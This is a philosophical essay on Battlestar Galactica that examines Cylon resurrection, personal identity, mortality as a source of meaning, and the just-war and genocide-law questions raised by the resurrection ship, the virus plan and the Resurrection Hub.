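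The choice between accounts of identity also affects who can be blamed. Walker points out that if the law followed the bodily account, a murderer could step into a replicator and come out as a new person with a clean record. He takes this as a reason to prefer the psychological account, but it shows only that the psychological account would make a better law. Under such a law, Caprica Six would have to answer for the attack on the Colonies. *A Footnote*, an article in the journal *KINO!*, argues that the series ultimately discards the philosophers' criteria of identity as irrelevant. But they can't be wholly irrelevant if Athena objects to being blamed for what Boomer did.

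### Dying on purpose

Even if the woman in the tank is the one who died, living forever this way may not be good for her. One reason is pain. Cavil's resurrections hurt more each time, and a Cylon who faced the same prospect might eventually prefer not to wake. But there is little evidence that this happens to Cylons in general. Leoben keeps going back to Starbuck even though she kills him five times, and D'Anna begins to seek out death.

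Battlestar Wiki's *Hero* describes how D'Anna's repeated deaths begin. She dreams that marines on Galactica have cornered her against a hatch marked "End of Line", and that she tells them to shoot. After the dream, she orders a Centurion, one of the Cylons' robot soldiers, to shoot her in the head and delete its record of doing so. She sees the vision of the five figures during this death. When she wakes in a new body, she tells another Three that there is something "beautiful, miraculous between life and death". She has herself killed again and again, hoping to see the figures' faces. In "Rapture" she finally sees them in a temple and dies, and Cavil meets her at the tank and tells her that the others are boxing her whole model.

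In *When the Non-Human Knows Its Own Death*, another chapter of the 2008 collection, Brian Willems interprets these deaths through the philosopher Martin Heidegger. For Heidegger, all living things perish, but only humans live with the knowledge that they will one day cease to exist. Anxiety about this can draw them away from chores and idle talk to consider their lives as a whole. Animals can't step back in this way, and Heidegger calls them "poor in world". Willems argues that resurrection keeps Cylons in the same condition, because death is temporary and repeatable for them and they have no real sense of it. He argues that they can grow only once resurrection is no longer possible.

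His example is a group of Cylons dying of a plague, out of reach of any resurrection ship. They crawl across the floor, join hands in a circle and pray for wisdom and "a measure of acceptance". Willems thinks they are shutting out their anxiety by holding on to the group. But people who ask for acceptance seem to know what is coming, and humans also pray together at deathbeds. Gina is a harder case for him. She has always been able to download, yet she understands the difference between dying and dying permanently so clearly that she betrays her people to make her own death permanent.

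Willems treats D'Anna as the great exception, arguing that boredom on the Cylon ships loosens her ties to everyday life and that dying repeatedly lets her know her own death firsthand, which no human can do. This seems to claim too much, because D'Anna expects to wake up every time. She experiences the death of a body, while Heidegger was writing about the prospect of not existing at all. If her deaths do teach her something, resurrection makes the lesson possible, so it can't simply be an obstacle to understanding death.

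### The rebels give up resurrection

In the fourth season, Natalie, a Number Six who leads one side in a Cylon civil war, has a similar thought. Her faction, the Twos, Sixes and Eights, wants to find the five unknown Cylons whom D'Anna saw. Cavil's faction, the Ones, Fours and Fives, violently opposes this. Cavil moves the resurrection ships out of range before attacking, so that rebels who die can't be resurrected. One rebel ship survives, and Natalie brings it to the humans and proposes that they destroy the Resurrection Hub together.

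Natalie gives different reasons in private and in public for giving up resurrection. Battlestar Wiki quotes both conversations in *Guess What's Coming to Dinner?* When Roslin asks her in private why the humans should trust her, Natalie answers, "Vengeance." Asked why she would give up her own resurrection, she says that the rebels can't go back. She also wants D'Anna, whose stored mind is in the Hub and who has seen the faces of the five. Later Roslin takes her before the Quorum, the fleet's council, which is angry that nobody consulted it. Natalie tells the Quorum that when her people began to die for good, each moment started to feel significant. "To live meaningful lives we must die, and not return," she says. She tells them that mortality, the flaw humans spend their lives worrying about, is what makes them whole.

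The speech may well be sincere, since she had watched her people die. But she gives it to mortals whose support she needs, after naming revenge as her motive. The rebels were also giving up less than it seems, because Cavil controlled all the resurrection ships and they had little hope of downloading anyway. Destroying the Hub would make their enemies mortal too.

In "The Hub", the rebels' craft tow human fighters into battle with the fighters' engines off, which hides half the attacking force. The attackers disable the Hub's faster-than-light drive, Helo and an Eight fetch D'Anna, and the fighters destroy the Hub with nuclear missiles. D'Anna says that every Cylon in the universe has now begun to die. The Eight says this is good "because now there's no difference", and that humans and Cylons can start to trust each other. Helo then breaks the agreement with the rebels by taking D'Anna straight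 to President Roslin, as Roslin had ordered.

Natalie's speech impressed at least two religious writers. First Things' *Anti Transhumanist Wisdom on Battlestar Gallactica* endorses it as a rebuke to people who hope that technology will make them immortal. Its author, who is nearly 59 and has a mother of almost 91, says that the approach of death sharpens his focus. Frisbie (2009), in *Evolve or Die*, calls Natalie "half right". Frisbie, a Christian, thinks death matters because new life is impossible without it, and she hopes for a resurrection that can't be reversed. That is nearly the opposite of Natalie's view, because if the best life begins after death and never ends, an ending can't be what gives life its value.

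A limited lifespan may well make people pay attention to their time. But Natalie makes the much stronger claim that an existence must end to have any value, and the series contains good evidence against this. Caprica Six fell in love with Baltar and came to regret a genocide while she could still download. Athena married Helo and had a child, and she used resurrection to save that child. All of this seems to have had value before the Hub was destroyed.

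The series also can't show what endless life does to anyone, because no Cylon has lived long enough. The present models are only about forty years old, so even Cavil is no older than many of the humans he is chasing. The rebels learn what it is like to lose friends for good and to fear for their own lives, but not whether they would have tired of living after a thousand years.

### The offer in "Daybreak"

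By the finale, Cavil's side still wants resurrection but can't rebuild it. The knowledge is split among the five who made the present models (Tigh, his wife Ellen, Tyrol, Anders and Roslin's former aide Tory Foster). Cavil has taken Hera, Athena's daughter, hoping to learn from her body how his people can survive. The humans and rebels get her back, but Cavil seizes her again at gunpoint in Galactica's command centre.

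According to Battlestar Wiki's *Daybreak, Part II*, Tigh then offers Cavil resurrection in return for the girl and permanent peace. Cavil accepts, releases her and calls off his forces. The five link their minds through Anders's tank and begin to send the plans. The link lets them see one another's memories, and Tyrol learns that Tory murdered his wife, Cally. He pulls out and strangles Tory. The transfer breaks off, Cavil's Cylons think the humans have tricked them, and the shooting starts again. Cavil kills himself, and a chance missile strike sends his base towards a black hole.

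Nobody in the scene treats Tigh's offer as cruel, though it would be if everyone had come to share Natalie's view. The makers think resurrection is worth having and a fair exchange for peace, and the Cylons lose it for the last time because Tyrol happens to discover a murder. The surviving Twos, Sixes and Eights settle with the humans on a new planet, where they will grow old and die. The story then jumps forward 150,000 years, so viewers never see whether mortality made them whole.

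## Is it wrong to kill a Cylon who can come back, or to stop her coming back?

In the fourth-season episode "Faith", a Number Six meets Jean Barolay, the resistance fighter who once killed her on New Caprica. The Six woke in a new body but has never got over that death. When Barolay says she would do it again, the Six kills her by smashing her head against the hull of a small spacecraft. Natalie, the rebel leader, kisses the distraught Six, then grabs Sam Anders's gun hand and pulls the trigger, shooting the Six. She doesn't come back, because no resurrection ship is nearby. Battlestar Wiki describes the killing as a form of justice for the humans, who are shocked by it.

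Barolay and Natalie killed the same woman. If Cylons are persons, Barolay destroyed her body and left her with the memory of a violent death, while Natalie took the rest of her life, which might have gone on indefinitely. In "Resurrection Ship", Cain instead takes away a rescue that every Cylon in the pursuing fleet is counting on, though some of them may never need it.

### What a Cylon loses

Killing a Cylon within range of a resurrection ship is something like a savage assault followed by deportation. She suffers, loses whatever she had where she died, and wakes up among her own people. That harm is serious, and in the case of Barolay's victim, it led to two more deaths.

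The comparison assumes that the woman who wakes in the tank is the one who died. If she is only a duplicate, Barolay killed the first Six as completely as Natalie killed the second, and the resurrection ship has never saved anyone. Destroying it would then be easier to defend, and all the earlier killings would be worse than the killers thought. People in the human fleet can't settle the question, so they shouldn't treat shooting a Cylon as trivial just because a new body is waiting.

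Killing a Cylon who is attacking someone can be justified, even though a permanent death may take far more years from her than it would from a human. An eighty-year-old man may shoot a twenty-year-old who is trying to kill him, if nothing less will stop her. Likewise, a human pilot with a Cylon fighter behind her can fire back without first working out where the nearest resurrection ship is.

Killing Cylon prisoners is harder to justify. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *BSG Blogging* (2007), a blog post that applies the philosopher Michael Walzer's work on just war to the series, argues that humans can't condemn Cylon atrocities while treating Cylons as if they were outside morality. Only moral beings can commit atrocities, so cancer can't, even though it kills people. If Cylons do, humans have to observe limits in fighting them. For example, humans may lock up soldiers who surrender, but not attack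 them.

The humans often execute Cylon prisoners anyway, which the post calls "emotionally satisfying but tactically questionable", since most of them resurrect. Executing a prisoner within range sends her home with everything she has learned. Executing her out of range stops her for good, but she was no longer a threat once she was securely in a cell. The post allows that a Cylon prisoner could stand trial for war crimes, and suggests that all Cylons may share the guilt because they decided on the attack by consensus. Executing her for those crimes would be punishment, however, and would require a trial.

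### Destroying the ship

The humans have a strong case for attacking the ship. Only about fifty thousand of them survive out of billions, and the Cylons hunting them learn from every defeat and return. If the Cylons they kill keep coming back, the humans will probably run out of pilots first. Cain wants the Cylons to start fearing death and hopes they will then give up the chase. That aim is fairly restrained for a commander who had civilians shot, because a frightened Cylon can save herself by staying away.

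The resurrection ship is much more like a weapon than a hospital. A Cylon might object that international law forbids armies to attack hospital ships, even though hospitals return many soldiers to the front. But a hospital ship can't save a pilot who deliberately crashes into her target, and it would lose its protection if it also gathered military intelligence. The resurrection ship saves such pilots and gathers intelligence, and it travels with the warships hunting the humans. Destroying it would still kill the Cylons who work aboard and any minds waiting for bodies. A reader of Doux Reviews was struck by the shots of bodies flying out of the wreck, but those bodies had never been conscious and had nothing to lose.

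Nobody in the human fleet seems to object to the attack. Moore mentions no objection in his commentaries on the two parts, and the moral struggles he describes are all about whether Adama and Cain should murder each other. In an early version of the story, which he recalls in the commentary on Part I transcribed by Battlestar Wiki, Roslin worried about the risk to human lives, because Cain wanted to use civilian ships as bait and Roslin wasn't sure Cain would come to their rescue. Roslin went along with the plan because destroying the resurrection ship gave the fleet its best chance of survival.

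### Gina's wish to die

Gina wants the ship destroyed so that she can die, whereas Cain hopes its loss will make Cylons afraid of dying. Gina's consent matters, because it is hard to say that the humans wrong her by removing a rescue she has begged to be without. But she can consent only for herself, and she also gives up the protection of the other Cylons in the pursuing fleet, who depend on the ship.

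Once the ship is gone, Gina still won't kill herself, because she considers suicide a sin, and she asks Baltar to shoot her instead. It isn't obvious why her God would object less to that. In his commentary on Part II, transcribed by Battlestar Wiki, Moore says that life is precious to the Cylons and that they neither give up their lives nor destroy life cavalierly. He calls this a contradictory element of their civilization, and adds that humans are just as conflicted about when to take a life. Moore's description understates the contradiction, since the Cylons have killed billions of people.

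Baltar refuses and tells her, "What you need is justice." The philosopher Jason Blahuta, writing in Eberl's collection *Battlestar Galactica and Philosophy* (2008), paraphrases this as "vengeance", which is closer to what happens. Cain isn't attacking Gina when Gina shoots her, so the killing is hard to call self-defence. In Gina's favour, no court in the fleet would have heard her complaint. In an early version of the scene, Gina killed nearly everyone in the Pegasus command centre, and Baltar telephoned Adama from among the bodies. Moore dropped this as over the top.

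Baltar refuses to kill Gina, even though she wants to die, but he lets her keep a gun to use on Admiral Cain, who wants to live. In that season's finale, Gina sets off a nuclear warhead on a civilian ship, killing herself and everyone else aboard.

### Who deserves to survive

On the night before the battle, Athena answers Adama that humanity may not deserve to survive, drawing on his own complaint that people still kill one another out of jealousy and greed. Her argument may explain why Cylons hate humans, but it can't justify their attack. If people lose their claim to live by killing out of jealousy and greed, the Cylons have surely lost theirs by killing billions. The argument also can't apply to the children who died in the attack.

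Moore says the series mostly raises questions and leaves viewers to answer them, but that it has a point of view when Adama spares Cain because one has to be "worthy of surviving". Blahuta thinks Adama's talk with Athena changed his mind. If so, a Cylon's words led Adama to spare a woman who had ordered another Cylon's torture, though Cain died a few hours later.

Adama spares Cain on this principle but doesn't apply it to the Cylons. By the time he states it, his pilots have destroyed the resurrection ship, and he expresses no regret. Starbuck, the officer he had chosen to kill Cain, isn't sure he is right even about humans. Before the battle, Cain tells her that a commander mustn't flinch from terrible acts when survival depends on them. Moore points out that Cain is in effect telling Starbuck to kill her. At Cain's funeral, Starbuck says that Cain didn't flinch, and that the fleet was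 probably safer with her than without her.

"Worthy of surviving" can also mean two things. Adama seems to mean that there are some things humans shouldn't do even to survive, and a season later he has to decide whether wiping out the Cylons is one of them. The phrase could instead mean that a people must earn the right to live, which is the Cylons' own argument for destroying humanity.

### The virus

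In "A Measure of Salvation", Adama's son Apollo leads a team aboard a drifting Cylon warship and finds its crew dying of a virus that doesn't harm humans. Battlestar Wiki's *A Measure of Salvation* says the other Cylons abandoned the ship because anyone who downloaded from it would carry the infection with her. Galactica's doctor can't cure the survivors, but he can keep them alive with medication. One of them, a Number Four called Simon, tells the humans how the disease spreads.

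Apollo proposes executing the prisoners within range of a resurrection ship, so that their minds will carry the virus to the other Cylons, which might kill them all. His plan depends on resurrection, which Cain wanted to stop. Helo, Athena's husband, calls the plan genocide. Apollo answers that Cylons were "built, not born" and have no sons or daughters. Helo replies that he had a daughter and held her in his arms.

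Adama is reluctant and says he can't proceed without an order from the president. Roslin gives it: "I have determined the Cylons be made extinct." Adama warns her that posterity doesn't look kindly on genocide, and she replies that at least "there'll be someone alive to hate us for it". Athena, who is immune because of antibodies from carrying her half-human child, won't interfere. Moore explains in Battlestar Wiki's *Podcast:A Measure of Salvation* that she has sworn an oath to Galactica and means to prove she is a person by keeping it, even if her entire race dies. In an early version, she killed the prisoners. In the finished episode, Helo kills them instead by tampering with the air supply to their cell, and they suffocate before a resurrection ship arrives.

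The writers argued over the plan much as the characters do. Some thought the humans would be fools not to use the virus against an enemy that had wiped out their worlds. Others asked what would make the humans any better than the Cylons if they did. Moore wasn't sure there was a clear answer, but he thought it depended partly on whether Cylons are people: "If they're a race of people, it's genocide." He told Solove and colleagues that Roslin has to believe they are just machines to contemplate the plan.

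### Blahuta's defence of the plan

Blahuta thinks the plan was justified even if Cylons are persons. He applies the two parts of just war theory, one of which requires a just cause. This means that the enemy is committing serious aggression, peaceful options aren't feasible and force has some chance of working. The Cylons attacked first, ignored an unconditional surrender and pursued the survivors. Helo says they tried to live with humans on New Caprica, but Blahuta replies that they ran it as an internment camp.

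Blahuta's case for a just cause holds even if the humans provoked the first attack. In a later episode, "Hero", Adama admits that he crossed the armistice line between the two sides before the attack, and he blames himself for leaving the Cylons no choice but to strike first. But a secret mission across a border can't justify killing billions of people.

A just war must also be fought justly, without aiming at civilians and without doing harm out of proportion to the goal. Blahuta argues that the Allied bombing of Dresden and the atomic bombing of Japan would struggle to pass this test, but that the virus plan would pass because the Cylons have no known civilians and the survival of the human species is at stake.

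His test leaves out the prisoners, who are sick, captive and unable to fight. Apollo wants to use their deaths as the weapon. Lawyers, Guns & Money says the virus could probably be justified as a "supreme emergency", Walzer's term for a threat so grave that a people may break the usual rules. But the post adds that the rules still apply if a just way of resisting is available.

Blahuta himself suggests that the humans could instead have loaded the virus into all of Galactica's weapons and broadcast a warning that they would use it if provoked. The Cylons might then have left them alone, or kept attacking without resurrection ships, which would have made them mortal and evened the odds. Blahuta calls this option obvious and feasible, and blames Roslin, Adama and Apollo as well as Helo for not thinking of it. But if he is right, the humans didn't need to exterminate the Cylons, so his defence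 of the plan fails.

The threat might not have worked for long. The Cylons were holding Athena's daughter, who was also immune, and Battlestar Wiki points out that they might have found a cure with her help. They could also have isolated an infected resurrection ship. Either measure, if it worked, would probably also have stopped Apollo's plan to wipe them out with the virus.

### Was Helo right to stop it?

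Blahuta finds it strange that Helo condemns genocide but kills five prisoners without asking them, and suggests they might have agreed to serve as hostages. But marines were about to shoot the prisoners, so Helo probably shortened their lives only slightly, and he did it to save their whole people. A better complaint is that Helo never tried again to persuade Adama, who already had misgivings.

Blahuta also considers Helo unfit to be an officer. He draws on Isaiah Berlin's reading of Machiavelli, in which private life calls for honesty and charity, and public life for strength and cunning. He thinks Athena has the right morality for a soldier because she raises her concerns and then follows orders. But armies also expect soldiers to refuse criminal orders, so his criticism of Helo depends on the plan having been justified.

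Adama suspects Helo but drops the matter. Slant Magazine's *Battlestar Galactica Recap* criticized the episode for leaving some characters' actions unpunished, and Jammer's Reviews asked why Helo didn't face a court-martial. Moore thought viewers would understand Helo's motives and wouldn't want to see him in the brig.

### Are there any Cylon civilians?

Blahuta admits that a few Cylons dissent, but says they still belong to a war machine that includes their whole race. Caprica Six is an obvious test of this claim, because she came to regret the attack on the Colonies, and she and Boomer persuaded most Cylons to try living with humans. Her dissent doesn't make her a civilian, though, because a soldier who privately opposes a war is still a soldier, and she took part in the occupation of New Caprica.

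Her dissent does weaken Blahuta's claim that the humans had few other options. At the end of the second season, Cavil told Adama and Roslin in person that the Cylons had had a change of heart and would stop pursuing the fleet, according to theLogBook's recap of *Lay Down Your Burdens*. They broke this promise by occupying New Caprica, so Roslin had good reason not to trust another. But the Cylons had moved from trying to kill every human to trying to rule them, and an enemy whose aims can change may be open to a threat or a bargain. Some of these dissenters, who would have died if the virus had worked, later joined the humans against Cavil.

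Athena is a better counterexample. She is a Cylon who serves as an officer on the human side, and an order to make the Cylons extinct would logically include her. Apollo's plan would have spared her only because she happened to be immune.

Even if every Cylon were a combatant, killing them all might still be genocide. *Genocide and Battlestar Galactica* (2006), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, applies the Rome Statute, the treaty that defines the crime for the International Criminal Court. Genocide means killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or harming them in certain other ways, intending to destroy the group as such. The motive doesn't matter, so self-defence is no excuse. Oddly, it wouldn't be genocide if Galactica killed every Cylon in ordinary battles without intending to destroy them as a group. Adil Haque replies under the post that the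 law should require an attack on civilians. He says no human society consists entirely of combatants, so the law has never had to deal with one.

Haque's amendment would clear Roslin if Blahuta is right that there are no Cylon civilians. But some Cylons can't fight at all, such as boxed Cylons, who have no bodies.

### Ending resurrection without ending the Cylons

Destroying the resurrection ship left the Cylons alive and gave them a choice. A Cylon who stopped hunting humans could go on living, though an accident far from home might now kill her. The virus would have killed her whatever she did. Making the Cylons mortal was an alternative to destroying them all, which one reader of Jammer's Reviews argues is the only way to win a war against enemies who don't die.

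This defence works less well for the later attack on the Resurrection Hub, which ended resurrection everywhere. Cylons almost never have children, so without resurrection they would die out unless they found another way to continue. The Rome Statute also counts preventing births as genocide when the aim is to destroy the group. The attackers' aim was to defeat Cavil, and many of them were Cylons who had agreed to give up their own immortality, so a charge of genocide probably fails. Still, the Hub held the stored minds of the Number Threes, and the attackers rescued only D'Anna. The rest seem to have died for good without taking any part in the battle.

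The philosopher David Roden's chapter in the same collection gives a reason to take the loss of resurrection seriously. He starts from John Rawls's idea that fair rules are the ones people would choose without knowing who they were going to be. Roden imagines choosing rules this way for a society of humans and Cylons. You would want everyone to have what they need for a decent life, but the two groups' needs differ. Humans need political rights, health care and an income. Cylons have almost perfect health and no courts or police, but they may need resurrection technology, which Roden counts among "the bare necessities of posthumanity". On this view, Cain took away something more like medical care than a luxury.

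Roden doesn't apply his test to the attack, but it seems to support Cain. Someone who might turn out to be one of the hunted humans would want the ship destroyed, because the next battle could kill all of them. If she turned out to be a Cylon, she could avoid most of the danger by leaving the humans alone. Apollo's virus is harder for her to accept, since she might be a Cylon who had never wanted the war and would die anyway. She might still accept it if human extinction were otherwise certain, but not before the humans had tried a threat like Blahuta's.

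Roden is not satisfied with giving each group its own rules, because that would create two separate societies with no basis for mutual respect. He suggests that justice between humans and Cylons may have to begin with how individuals treat one another. When Roslin promises to spare Leoben and then has him thrown out of an airlock, even Starbuck, who has been torturing him, objects. Helo shot Athena when he first found out what she was, but Roden thinks he has since "had his moral compass enlarged" enough to save her whole race. Roden doesn't mention that Helo saved them by suffocating five Cylons.
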